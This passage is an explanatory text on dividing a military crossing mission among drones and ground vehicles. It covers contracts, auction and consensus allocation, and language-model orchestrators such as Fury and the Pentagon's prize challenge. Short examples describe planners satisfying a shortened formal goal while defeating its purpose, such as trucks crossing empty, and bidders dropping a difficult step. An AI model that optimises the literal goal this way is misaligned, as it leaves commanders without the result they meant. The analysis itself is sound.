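An assume-guarantee contract for one machine pairs an assumption about the other machines with a guarantee about its own behavior. The machine satisfies the contract if it keeps the guarantee whenever the assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the machine can do anything without breaking the contract.

This check can fail when contracts depend on each other. Suppose each of two drones guarantees to watch the bridge on the assumption that the other is watching it. If both leave, the bridge is unwatched, but neither drone has broken its contract because both assumptions are false.

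Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, proved exactly when contracts of this kind add up to the overall specification:

- Whatever one group of machines assumes about a machine outside it must follow from that machine's own specification. In symbols, *S*ⱼ ⊆ *W*ⱼ, where *S*ⱼ is the set of behaviours that machine *j*'s specification allows and *W*ⱼ is the set that the group assumes.
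- The dependencies must not form a circle. One group depends on another if the second is physically able to violate the first one's assumption.

The engineer can break the circle at the bridge in several ways. One is to plan for both drones as a single group, so neither has to assume anything about the other. Another is to make one drone's guarantee unconditional. A third is to have each drone guarantee to keep its own rule for one more minute if the other has kept its rule so far. Both start out keeping their rules, so neither can be the first to break them. Kanno and colleagues mention this third approach but know of no method that builds suitable controllers for every temporal-logic specification.

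*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows circular assumptions by design. Each agent has a shield, software that restricts its actions, and the shield may rely on all the other agents' safety rules. Engineers must therefore justify the rules together instead of one at a time.

A contract should also cover what happens when an assumption fails. Drone A can watch until B returns only if B returns before A's battery runs out, and B's charger may break. Under a ten-minute time limit, A calls the reserve drone and tells the battalion if B isn't back by then. Every contract in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) includes a time limit, along with a subtask, its shared events, a required probability of success, and the order in which to attempt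 subtasks. The contracts don't name particular machines, so any machine that can meet one may take it on.

One of Klukas and Neary's tests was a maze in which a knight, a rook and a king, moving as in chess, pressed plates to open gates. The team had to press the yellow plate twice. At first only the knight could reach it, and later the rook pressed it while the knight held down another plate. They number repeated events like these so that the rook can ignore the first press. Similarly, the reserve drone at the river could ignore every handover except the one it takes part in. On three benchmarks, their teams succeeded in every final evaluation, and comparable methods needed roughly 7 to 11 times as much training time. Their guarantee assumes that machines not working on a subtask stay out of the way. A ground vehicle parked on the track to the ford would violate that assumption.

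Small risks add up when every machine has to succeed. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) bounds the team's chance of success when the split is valid and the machines synchronise on shared events. With *N* machines, that chance is at least the sum of their individual chances minus (*N* − 1), and at most the lowest individual chance. If five machines each succeed 95% of the time, the team's guaranteed minimum is only 75%. To guarantee 95% for the team, each machine would need to succeed 99% of the time.

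Splitting a task can also rule out good plans. Kanno and colleagues note that planning for smaller groups takes less work, but each group has to allow for more uncertainty about its neighbours, so its plans become more cautious. When the method in *Optimal Planning and Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) splits an "eventually" task, it sometimes narrows the task's time window. Completing the parts still completes the task, but a plan that would have succeeded in the wider window may be rejected.

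No general method exists yet for checking that subgoals add up to the purpose. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found no study that offers a way to verify systems of agents part by part, whatever their arrangement. It recommends using contracts to develop such a method.

### A checklist for reviewers

Most staffs won't have a proof, but a reviewer can still look for the usual faults by hand.

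| Check | Question to ask | A fault at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | If every subgoal succeeds, how could the purpose still fail? | The ford is open and marked, but no subgoal includes telling the convoy to go there |
| Shared resources | Do two subgoals need the same machine, charger, road or radio channel? | An unbroken watch takes two drones at the bridge and two at the ford, and the team has three |
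| Timing | Do the gaps and deadlines still fit in the worst case, including where one period meets the next? | Ten minutes at the end of one hour run into ten at the start of the next |
| Side effects | Can achieving one subgoal undo another or break a limit? | The vehicles marking the lane churn up the bank, and loaded trucks get stuck |
| Conditional subgoals | Which subgoals matter only while another condition holds, and what ends them? | The lane markers stay in place after the river rises, and lead trucks into deep water |

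The sufficiency question is the hardest because the reviewer has to think of what is missing from the plan. It may help to have someone who didn't write the subgoals answer it.

### What a proof cannot show

A proof compares the subgoals with the formal goal. It can't show that the formal goal is the one the commander meant.

*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Temporal Logic Goals*, a later paper by Schillinger and colleagues, gives an example of how a formula can differ from the purpose behind it. The mission is to empty a paper bin beside a desk and to have an empty bin there afterwards. The formula doesn't require the same bin to come back, although a reader would probably picture that. The software can therefore have one robot take the full bin away while another brings a different one. The researchers treat this as a useful discovery because two robots can share the work.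 They also point out that the formula doesn't require the robot to empty the bin at a service location, although their description of the building says rubbish is disposed of there. The proof that the split is correct holds either way, but whether the result is acceptable depends on whether the person at the desk wanted that particular bin back.

In the river example, suppose the brigade commander wants 40 trucks on the far bank by 18:00, "loaded and able to drive on", but an engineer shortens this to "40 trucks are on the far bank by 18:00". The ford is too soft for loaded trucks, so the planner has them unload on the near bank and drive across empty. All 40 arrive on time, and a proof that the subgoals achieve the formal goal would be correct, but the town gets no aid because their cargo is still on the near bank.

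## Dividing the subgoals among the machines

Even if the subgoals add up to the purpose, machines still have to carry them out. After the bridge collapses, the battalion can divide the jobs at both crossings among its five machines in many ways.

Most methods estimate how well each machine would do each job and then look for the assignment with the highest total. When the jobs affect one another's value, choosing the best machine for each job may not produce the best team.

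### Kinds of allocation problem

*A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) defines a task as a subgoal that the team needs for its overall goal and that a robot can achieve independently of the other subgoals. Each robot estimates its utility for a task as the expected quality of the result minus the expected cost. A robot that would produce quality 20 at a cost of 10 is therefore just as good a choice as one that would produce quality 15 at a cost of 5.

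They sorted allocation problems by three questions:

- Can a robot do several tasks at once, or only one?
- Does a task ever need several robots?
- Does the software assign only the current tasks, or does it also schedule later ones?

If each robot does one task, each task needs one robot, and nobody schedules ahead, software can find the best assignment quickly. Most other combinations are NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The unbroken watch on the bridge is one of the harder problems because it takes two drones and a schedule for relieving them.

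Gerkey and Matarić recognised that their definition leaves out many real problems. For example, when robots carry goods along several roads, the value of a road to one robot depends on how many others are blocking it. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* (Korsah, Stentz and Dias, 2013) extended the classification to tasks that affect one another. Sims (2022) lists the taxonomy's four classes of dependency, which the table applies to the crossing.

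| Dependency | What a job's value depends on | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the machine that does it | A ground vehicle measures the road surface near the battalion's post |
| In-schedule | The same machine's other jobs | Checking the track to the ford is cheap for a drone that is going there anyway |
| Cross-schedule | What the other machines do | A second drone at the bridge adds little if one is there already |
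| Complex | Also how somebody breaks the task down | The team needs a ground vehicle at the ford only if it marks the lane with posts |

### Two drones and two doubtful crossings

Suppose it rained heavily the night before the operation. The battalion's engineers estimate that the bridge is usable with probability 0.7 and the ford with probability 0.6. If a crossing is usable, a drone sent there confirms it with probability 0.8, and a drone never confirms an unusable crossing. Two drones are ready, and the battalion wants at least one confirmed crossing.

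A drone on its own has a 0.56 chance of success at the bridge (0.7 × 0.8) and a 0.48 chance at the ford (0.6 × 0.8). If each drone's software compares only those two numbers, both drones fly to the bridge.

| Assignment | Calculation | Chance of a confirmed crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the bridge | 0.7 × (1 − 0.2²) | 0.672 |
| One at each | 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.48) | 0.771 |
| Both at the ford | 0.6 × (1 − 0.2²) | 0.576 |

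Once the first drone is assigned to the bridge, a second one adds 0.112 to the team's chance there (0.672 − 0.56) but 0.211 at the ford (0.771 − 0.56). Software that bids according to these gains therefore sends the second drone to the ford, although a drone on its own would do better at the bridge.

The drones' purpose, to give the battalion a confirmed crossing, affects the allocation through the quantity the software adds up, which here is the chance of achieving that purpose. If a programmer had instead scored the task as written, "watch the north bridge", a drone at the ford would have added nothing to the score, and the software would have sent the second drone north as well.

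The calculation assumes that the bridge and the ford fail independently, which is doubtful after heavy rain because high water can damage both. If *q* is the probability that both are usable, sending one drone to each gives a chance of 1.04 − 0.64*q*. If they fail independently, *q* is 0.42. Sending both drones to the bridge is better only when *q* exceeds 0.575, and *q* can't exceed 0.6, the probability that the ford is usable. So splitting the drones is better unless the ford is almost never usable without the bridge.

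### One computer for the whole team

With only five machines and a working radio link, the battalion can have one computer try every assignment. If each machine can go to the bridge, go to the ford or stay in reserve, there are 243 possible assignments (3⁵). The computer can calculate the whole team's chance of success for each one, which accounts for dependencies between machines. The number of assignments triples with every extra machine, so a large team needs a method that doesn't try them all.

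The standard algorithm for the simplest kind of problem is the Hungarian method, published in 1955. It takes a table of every robot's utility for every task and finds the best assignment without trying every possible one. Gerkey and Matarić used it to match 300 robots to 300 tasks in less than a second on a 700 MHz Pentium III.

But each entry in the table is a fixed number, so the table can't show that a second drone at the bridge is worth 0.112 if the first is there and 0.56 if it isn't. The assignment then depends on how somebody listed the tasks. If the list has one place at each crossing, the method sends one drone to each, so whoever wrote the list has already decided to split them. If it has two places at each, the method counts 0.56 twice for the bridge and sends both drones there, because the total of 1.12 is higher than 1.04. No probability can be 1.12, so the total no longer measures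 what the battalion wants.

A central program can instead divide the machines using a value for every possible group. This is the set partitioning problem, which airlines also solve to schedule their crews. It is NP-hard, but Gerkey and Matarić noted that approximate methods had handled instances with hundreds of rows and columns in tens of seconds at most, on workstations from the mid-1990s. Someone still has to supply the value of each group, and the number of possible groups doubles with each added machine.

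The central computer may also have too little information about the machines to estimate their costs. In *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026), each robot estimates its own cost for bundles of tasks, so the robots don't have to share models of how they work. A central program then picks a set of bundles that don't conflict. Accurate estimates take a lot of computing, so each robot first searches many bundles using rough estimates and makes accurate ones only for the promising bundles.

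### Selling tasks to the highest bidder

In an auction, the robots calculate their own utilities and the software gives each task a price. Each robot picks the task where its utility exceeds the price by the most. If several robots want the same task, its price goes up. Suppose the bridge has one place, worth 56 points to either drone, and the ford has one, worth 48. Both drones bid for the bridge until its price reaches 8 points. The bridge is then worth 48 points after subtracting the price, the same as the ford, so one of the drones can take the ford. When no two robots want the same task, the assignment is the best possible, provided the utilities are independent.

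The six robot systems that Gerkey and Matarić analysed mostly use a simpler rule: give a task to the best available robot, then go on to the next task. This greedy rule can waste a flexible machine. Suppose a drone is worth 10 points at the bridge and 9 at the ford, while a ground vehicle is worth 9 at the bridge and nothing at the ford, because it can't get there in time. The greedy rule sends the drone to the bridge for 10 points, which leaves the ground vehicle without a useful job. Sending the drone to the ford and the ground vehicle to the bridge would have scored 18.

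With independent utilities and all the tasks known at the start, the greedy rule always achieves at least half of the best possible total utility. If tasks arrive one at a time and robots can't switch tasks, the guarantee falls to a third of what a planner with hindsight could have achieved. No method can guarantee more without some forecast of the tasks to come. A battalion that wants to respond well to surprises should therefore let machines give up jobs they have already accepted, or keep some machines free.

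These are worst cases. Gerkey and Matarić had heard that greedy allocation worked extremely well on typical robot problems, but knew of no analysis that explained why.

### Agreeing without an auctioneer

An ordinary auction needs somebody to collect the bids. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two methods that let vehicles agree among themselves on who does which task. The better known, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, alternates between two phases.

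In the bidding phase, each machine builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle. It adds whichever task gains it the most, given the tasks already in the bundle, and skips any task on which it can't beat the highest bid it knows of. In the agreement phase, neighbouring machines exchange lists showing which machine is winning each task and with what bid. A machine that finds a higher bid on one of its tasks gives up that task and every task it added later, then bids again. The process ends when the lists stop changing.

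Here is a small case with two drones and three jobs at the ford:

1. Drone A bids 9 on surveying the ford, then 7 on checking the track, then 4 on photographing the far bank. The last two bids assume that it will already be nearby.
2. Drone B has enough battery for one job and bids 8 on the track.
3. They exchange lists, and A loses the track to B. A also gives up the far bank, although nobody outbid it there, because its bid of 4 assumed a route along the track.
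4. A works out that the far bank is worth only 3 to it after the survey, and bids 3. B has no battery left for it, so A wins. Nothing changes in the next exchange, and they start work.

*Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) restates the result that the algorithm always reaches an assignment without conflicts and that, when the total score is made up of individual scores, this assignment is worth at least half of the best possible. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns (submodularity), which means that adding other tasks must never make a task more valuable. Messages between the machines must also get through, relayed by other machines if necessary.

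Half of the best result can be very little. In the two-drone example, the best chance is 0.771, and a single drone at the ford does better than half of that, which is about 0.386.

In the standard version, a machine's bid depends only on the tasks in its own bundle. That covers in-schedule dependencies, such as the check of the track, which takes little extra effort, but not cross-schedule ones. To bid 0.112 on the bridge instead of 0.56, a drone's software has to account for where the other drone is going.

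### What a machine adds to the team

The same calculation can guide machines that keep adjusting their choices or learn them by trial and error. Each machine gets a score equal to the team's value minus the value the team would have without that machine. Researchers call this a difference reward:

```
D(i) = V(the whole team) − V(the team without machine i)
```

The second term doesn't depend on what machine *i* does, so if a machine raises its difference reward by changing its choice, the team's value rises by the same amount. With both drones at the bridge, each has a difference reward of 0.112. Either drone could raise its reward by 0.099, to 0.211, by moving to the ford, and the team's chance would also rise by 0.099.

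If every machine received the team's full value as its reward, each machine's options would be ranked in the same order as under the difference reward. But in a large team, one machine's contribution is hard to detect among the effects of the other machines' choices, so learning from the full value is slow. The difference reward removes most of this noise, though it requires a model of the team's value that can estimate what would have happened without the machine.

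The drones also have to take turns moving. If both calculate at the same moment that moving to the ford would raise the team's chance, and both move, that chance drops to 0.576.

Scoring each machine on its own can lose much more than in the two-drone example, where the team still gets 87% of the best value. Suppose there are five machines and five sites, one worth 11 points and the rest worth 10 each, and a second machine at a site adds nothing. If each machine earns the full value of the site it visits, all five go to the 11-point site, and the team scores 11 points out of a possible 51. With more machines and sites, this fraction can become arbitrarily small.

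With difference rewards, the loss is limited. Suppose the team has reached an assignment *S* in which no machine can raise its difference reward by switching jobs. Let *o*ᵢ be the job that machine *i* has in the best assignment, and let *S*₋ᵢ be *S* without machine *i*. In the calculation, machines may do two jobs at once.

```
V(best) ≤ V(S + best)                              extra work never hurts
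        ≤ V(S) + sum of [V(S + oᵢ) − V(S)]         diminishing returns
        ≤ V(S) + sum of [V(S₋ᵢ + oᵢ) − V(S₋ᵢ)]     diminishing returns
        ≤ V(S) + sum of [V(S) − V(S₋ᵢ)]            nobody gains by switching
        ≤ 2 × V(S)                                 diminishing returns
```

So the team gets at least half of the best value, even though each machine considers only its own reward. Game theorists call the ratio between the best outcome and the worst stable outcome the price of anarchy, and here it is at most 2. The first line may not hold at the river, where a third vehicle on the track to the ford may well make the outcome worse.

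### Machines that are useful only together

Martin and colleagues describe a rescue in which a drone needs a ground vehicle to bring the victim out. An auction that adds one machine at a time never starts in this case, because neither machine adds anything on its own. The ford poses a similar problem, since a ground vehicle can't safely mark a lane until a drone has surveyed the water.

Returns increase in these cases instead of diminishing, so the guarantee of half no longer applies. Rossano, Lim and How (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards*, add that machines that rely on local agreement may then fail to settle on an assignment. Their method, AURA, uses a central auctioneer and is designed for missions where a robot may turn out to need help. In their example, search robots look for people after a disaster, and debris may block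 the way until a clearing robot arrives.

A bid in AURA is how much an assignment would add to the whole team's expected score, averaged over samples of which searches will need help. A clearing robot therefore bids more for a routine job if it is near a search that may get stuck. Only the nearest robot counts as the helper, so the others add nothing by crowding around the same search. The auctioneer accepts one bid at a time, for the same reason that the two drones have to take turns, and robots may bid for tasks that others already hold. Each accepted change must raise the team's score by at least a small fixed amount, so the auction eventually ends.

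Rossano and colleagues simulated six robots with ten tasks in 40 random environments. When the search robots had plenty of time to look for a way around unexpected debris, the results were:

| Method | Value lost | Urgent deadlines missed, of 3 | Routine deadlines missed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 5.3% | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Assigning spare robots to risky tasks | 7.4% | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| A version of the bundle algorithm that averages over possible outcomes | 23.1% | 0.95 | 0.59 |

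AURA left some routine work undone to protect the searches, which were worth four times as much. It has no guarantee of how close its assignments come to the best one, and Rossano and colleagues call finding such a guarantee for greedy methods on these problems an open challenge. At the river, a similar method might assign a spare ground vehicle to check the track to the ford. The vehicle would be useful there all afternoon, and if the bridge fell, it could start marking a lane within minutes instead of first driving for 25 minutes.

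*Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses the decentralised algorithm to assign observations to satellites, but changes the bids. A satellite's score doesn't always show diminishing returns, so the software warps the bids to keep the agreement phase working, and they no longer match the scores exactly. Waiting for the usual stopping condition would also have left too little time to schedule the observations.

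### Letting the bidder change the plan

In the methods described so far, the machines bid on tasks that somebody else had broken down. In *Market-based Multirobot Coordination for Complex Tasks*, Zlot and Stentz (2006) auction whole task trees. Robots can bid on single steps or on a task higher in the tree, and a robot that bids on a higher task may replace the steps on offer with its own plan. Zlot and Stentz compared this method with existing ones in simulated reconnaissance of several areas, and also ran it on two teams of real robots, one indoors and one outdoors.

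Suppose the battalion auctions the survey of the ford as two steps, a close look at each bank. The bids are in minutes of flying, so the lowest wins.

| On offer | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Check the near bank | 5 | 7 |
| Check the far bank | 9 | 6 |
| Survey the whole ford | 8, with its own plan | 13 |

The steps take a total of 11 minutes (5 + 6) if they are sold separately. Drone A offers to do the whole survey in 8 minutes by flying once down the middle of the river, high enough to photograph both banks at once, so it wins. A subordinate under mission command is expected to show this kind of initiative.

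But the staff may have asked for a close look at the far bank because loaded trucks could sink there, and a picture from that height won't show how soft the ground is. If only the step itself reflected that reason, Drone A removed the reason when it dropped the step. The auction compares flying times, so a plan that leaves out the difficult step has an advantage.

The higher task therefore needs its own test of success, such as "the battalion knows whether both banks will carry a loaded truck", before a bidder replaces any steps. This is fairly easy for reconnaissance, because software can measure how much of an area a plan would cover. Limits must also stay attached to the task. *Complex Task Allocation in Mixed-Initiative Delegation* describes task trees for drones in which the final allocation must satisfy time limits and dependencies between tasks.

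A machine has more room for initiative when it buys a higher-level task at auction. A machine that buys "watch the north bridge" can choose a better viewpoint. One that buys "keep the battalion informed about a usable crossing" can also leave for the ford when the bridge falls. To use that freedom well, it needs to know the purposes above its task, but the auction doesn't require the seller to include them.

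Bidding at several levels also takes more computation. Zlot's thesis, *An Auction-Based Approach to Complex Task Allocation for Multirobot Teams*, analyses the trade-off between solution quality and the time needed to find a solution. In a related method, described in *Market-based Multi-robot coordination with HTN planning*, each robot uses a hierarchical planner to work out its bids, so the team breaks tasks down and allocates them at the same time.

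### Messages, broken links and lost machines

A central computer needs every machine's utility for every task, which for *n* machines and *n* tasks means *n*² values. An auction usually needs far fewer messages. The difference matters less for small teams, because a machine can put all its values into one message. Gerkey and Matarić thought a central solution was probably better for teams of fewer than about 200 robots, so it would probably suit five machines at a river, as long as they can reach the computer.

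When machines settle conflicts among themselves, most of the necessary messages are local because, as Whitten, Johnson and colleagues point out, machines near each other are the ones likely to want the same tasks. Real machines don't bid in synchronized rounds, so Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, worked on a version of the bundle algorithm for messages that arrive at irregular times. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* reports that a later variant, which broadcasts only when certain events occur, cut communication by 52% with equally good allocations.

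Lost messages are a bigger problem. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, compared six decentralised methods in simulations where four robots had to visit ten places. One experiment tested five of the methods, leaving out the one that handles only one task per robot at a time. The robots stayed still and had up to 500 rounds of messages to agree on a complete plan. A plan counted as stable if it gave every place to exactly one robot and then stopped changing.

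| Method | Stable plans out of 100, no messages lost | Stable plans out of 100, half of messages lost | Typical computing time, no messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle algorithm, asynchronous version | 98 | 9 | 87 ms |
| Performance impact: robots compare how much each place adds to their routes | 70 | 3 | 166 ms |
| Genetic algorithm: robots evolve plans for the whole team and exchange them | 100 | 4 | 1,346 ms |
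| Hybrid: each robot predicts its teammates' plans and checks them against messages | 100 | 100 | 53 ms |
| Distributed Hungarian method: every robot solves the whole problem itself | 100 | 100 | 5 ms |

The distributed Hungarian method did so well because it sent no messages about the allocation. All four robots started with identical data, so each could calculate the same plan on its own. The battalion could use this at the river by loading the same probabilities and tie-breaking rule into both drones before take-off. Drone 1 would then go to the bridge and Drone 2 to the ford without exchanging messages. If they relied on a message and it got lost, both might choose the bridge, and the team's chance would drop from 0.771 to 0.672.

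This works only while the machines have the same information. If Drone 1 detects that the bridge has collapsed and Drone 2 isn't told, they are solving different problems, and each may leave a job to the other. In Lott and Honary's main experiment, where the robots moved and replanned with poor communication links, robots using the distributed Hungarian method made an average of 1.7 visits per mission to places a teammate had already visited, compared with about 1.4 for the genetic algorithm and the hybrid.

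The same experiment also makes the bundle algorithm look much less fragile. Its robots kept reallocating tasks as they travelled, and the longest route any robot took was only about 10% longer than with the best method, on average across 24 kinds of poor link. A misunderstanding usually adds some travel when the job is to visit places, but it is more serious when the job is to keep watch, because it can leave a crossing unwatched.

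Lott and Honary tested lost messages but not lost robots. If a central computer fails, nobody can assign anything until a replacement takes over. Auctions spread that risk, and Nunes, in a thesis on allocating tasks that have deadlines or a fixed order, describes auction-based schedules as robust to the failure of any single robot. But somebody has to notice the failure first. Suppose Drone B wins the job of watching the ford with a high bid and crashes at 14:30. The other machines' lists still show it as the winner. Unless the designers have put a time limit on bids, no machine will take over, and when the bridge falls half an hour later, the battalion will believe that a drone is watching the ford.

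A simple fix is to make each winner renew its claim every minute and to reopen the task after three missed renewals. The machine that takes over needs the task's purpose and limits as well as its name, or it may take on the job without knowing the reason for it. The time limit also has to suit the radio link. If each message has an independent 50% chance of being lost, three renewals in a row from a working drone will all be lost one time in eight, and a second drone may set off for a crossing that already has one.

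## Using language models to divide a mission among machines

Before a planner or an auction can divide a mission, specialists have to write the recipes, formulas and scores it uses. With an orchestrator built on a language model, an officer can instead type or speak the mission in ordinary language, and the model works out the subgoals and chooses a machine for each. An officer who can't write a temporal-logic formula can later change the mission by typing another sentence. But the sentence may pass through several pieces of software on its way to the vehicles, and any of them can leave out the reason for the job.

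### From the operator's sentence to the drones

At 13:45 the battalion's operator might type:

> Keep us informed about a crossing that a loaded truck can use, until the last truck is over. Stay out of the town.

A typical orchestrator then works in a cycle:

1. The model takes in the sentence together with a list of the machines, their abilities and their positions. It extracts the goal, the limits and the event that ends the job.
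2. It drafts a plan. Two drones take turns at the bridge, the third flies to the ford once to check it, and the ground vehicles wait beside the road.
3. The operator approves the plan or corrects it.
4. The orchestrator sends each machine its task, either as a sentence or as a structured message that the vehicle's software accepts.
5. The machines send back pictures, positions and progress, and software decides which of these reports affect the plan.
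6. If one does, the model drafts a new plan. Some systems return to the operator for approval at this point, and others go straight to tasking.

The purpose is easiest to lose at step 4. Drone 1 may receive only this:

```
vehicle:   drone 1
action:    observe
place:     north bridge
from:      14:00
report:    every 10 minutes
```

This hardly matters while the radio link works, because the orchestrator still has the operator's sentence and can send drone 1 to the ford when the pictures show rubble. If the link drops at 14:55, the drone has only the message, which doesn't mention trucks or a usable crossing, so the drone films the rubble. Adding two lines for the battalion's and the brigade's purposes would take almost no bandwidth, but they would help only a drone whose software can interpret them.

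Approval gives the operator a chance to catch a misreading, much as Sherman's letter let Grant check what Sherman had understood. Approval works badly if the plan lists only movements. If the model has taken "a crossing" to mean the north bridge, it may write "drones 1 and 2 alternate at the bridge", the same line it would have written had it understood the order. The operator would be more likely to notice the mistake if the plan also had to list the events that would change the plan, because the list would omit the collapse of the bridge.

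### Fury's layers and its approval step

The US company Scout AI (2026) first publicly showed its Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator on 18 February 2026, with one ground vehicle and several drones. According to TechSpot, which drew on reporting by *Wired*, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models on the vehicles, each with about 10 billion parameters. Each smaller model acted as an independent agent and sent commands to the driving or flight-control software beneath it.

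The layers probably exist more because of limits on weight and electrical power than because of military doctrine. A small drone can't carry the computers that the largest models need, and it can't wait for a distant model to decide every turn. The layers still resemble a chain of command, with a planner at the top, an agent with some freedom on each vehicle, and controllers that follow commands exactly.

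Scout AI says Fury builds a plan from the commander's objective and submits it for approval before acting. It says the system then gives each vehicle a task in natural language, monitors progress and adjusts the plan. The company also claims that Fury enforces limits on the whole fleet, such as timing, priorities and who may authorise what, and that it can write instructions for a new vehicle after processing the vehicle's documentation. The announcement doesn't include the number of trials or a failure rate. TechSpot reported that the company estimated the system needed at least another year of development.

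The commander's approval covers the original plan but not later changes to it. Scout AI places the approval step before execution and describes the human's later role as supervision. That is compatible with TechSpot's report that the last stage of the demonstration ran without real-time human intervention. A commander who approves the bridge plan at 13:45 has not approved sending the ground vehicles south at 15:01, and the ability to make such changes is one of Fury's main selling points.

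Scout AI doesn't specify whether the smaller models receive the commander's objective or only their own tasks. Its announcement mentions "updated intent" that keeps the vehicles in line with the commander's objectives, which might include a purpose or might just mean new orders. The vehicles' models could probably make use of a purpose if they received one. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes Fury as a vision-language-action model, a type that turns video and a written instruction directly into commands for the robot, so the written instruction could include a sentence about the trucks as well as the task.

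### The Pentagon's orchestrator

The US military wants software of this kind from several suppliers. On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million (DIU, 2026). The challenge is to build an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by vehicles of any make. Companies had until 25 January to enter, and only those that completed one round of tests could go on to the next.

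Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the autonomous warfare group, said commanders should be able to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. His list covers most of what is in the team's record at the crossing, but not the purpose. He also wants the human to understand what the system is doing and why, so he expects the system to report its reasons. Since DIU asks for commander's intent, companies could reasonably include a way for commanders to give the machines their reasons too.

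The sample orders in the guidance to companies, quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, are more modest. One puts five craft into a particular formation. Another tells them to hold position and save battery until a threat crosses a named line. The first is a basic command on Holder's scale. The second is a better task than "watch the north bridge" because it includes the event that ends the waiting, but it doesn't include the reason for waiting. An orchestrator could carry out both orders perfectly and still be unable to act on intent.

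Under the same guidance, the software must work with an intermittent link and may eventually have to run without access to remote computers. It must also show operators realistically how good communications are and what the machines are doing on their own, so that nobody thinks they have control when they don't. At the river, for example, a drone that last reported twelve minutes ago shouldn't appear on the battalion's screen in the same green as one that reported ten seconds ago.

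Breaking Defense expected the stages to follow one another over six months. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon announced on 19 November that it had advanced the programme and promised to publish the results when the challenge was complete. So ten months after the launch, the public still had no figures on how often an orchestrator carried out an order as the commander meant it.

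The programme may soon move to a new command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of robotic systems in all the services, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). It is separate from the command that the Army plans for itself. It needs legislation from Congress, and a team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command in the meantime. Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. Max Strasiser, who co-leads Project Agincourt, also spoke for the Orchestrator in the November announcement.

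Language models are also being tried in planning, before anyone tasks a vehicle. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates and compares courses of action, the alternative plans that a military staff weighs. The laboratory took it to a large Army exercise in California in July 2026 and hopes it will cut planning time from hours or days to seconds.

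Amar Marathe, the programme's manager, regards communicating intent to machines across a scattered team of soldiers and systems as a major scientific hurdle. Leaders at several echelons can direct COA-GPT partly by drawing on a shared map. This could help with nesting, because the brigade and the battalion would be marking the same map. But a line on a map, like the boundary around the town, doesn't show why it was drawn. The laboratory reports no measurements of whether the plans served the leaders' intent.

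### A manager that replans when something happens

*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai B and colleagues, 2025) describes CoMuRoS, a system in which one language model acts as manager and each robot has its own model.

The manager's instructions combine fixed rules for classifying, allocating and replanning tasks with changing information, including the user's commands, the conversation so far, the state of each robot and task, and any events. The manager classifies the job as independent tasks, a sequence, closely coordinated movement, or something the team can't do. Each robot's model then turns the robot's task into a short program made from functions that engineers wrote in advance, such as finding or reaching an object.

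One experiment shows what this adds to a planner with fixed recipes. The researchers told a quadruped robot to carry an object and a wheeled robot with an arm to approach a bottle. Halfway through, a person knocked the object to the ground, and a third robot detected the fall and reported it. The manager inferred from a description of the robots that the arm couldn't reach the quadruped's back while it was standing. Without a prewritten recipe for any of these steps, it commanded the quadruped to sit, had the wheeled robot put the object back, and then returned both to their original jobs. This worked in nine of ten trials, and in the tenth the manager put the new steps in the wrong order. With so few trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

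In another test, a ball fell outside the box that three robots were carrying, and no robot could pick it up. The manager gave the job to the human user, who put the ball in the box. The robots completed the delivery in all five trials. Giving the job to the user serves the same function as the hierarchical planner's last-resort method.

Borate and colleagues also tested the manager on 22 written scenarios of three tasks each, running eight language models five times on every task. The best model, Grok 3, matched work to the robots' abilities 98% of the time, but an expert judged that only 91% of its plans would succeed. So some plans gave every robot work it could do but would not have completed the whole job, and checking each robot's abilities can't detect that fault.

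In a separate set of five scenarios in which something changed, the new plans were correct every time. The researchers supplied each event as a written description, and scored a new plan only if the first plan had been correct and the event was relevant. The test therefore left out a hard part of the job at the river, recognising that something in a drone's pictures matters.

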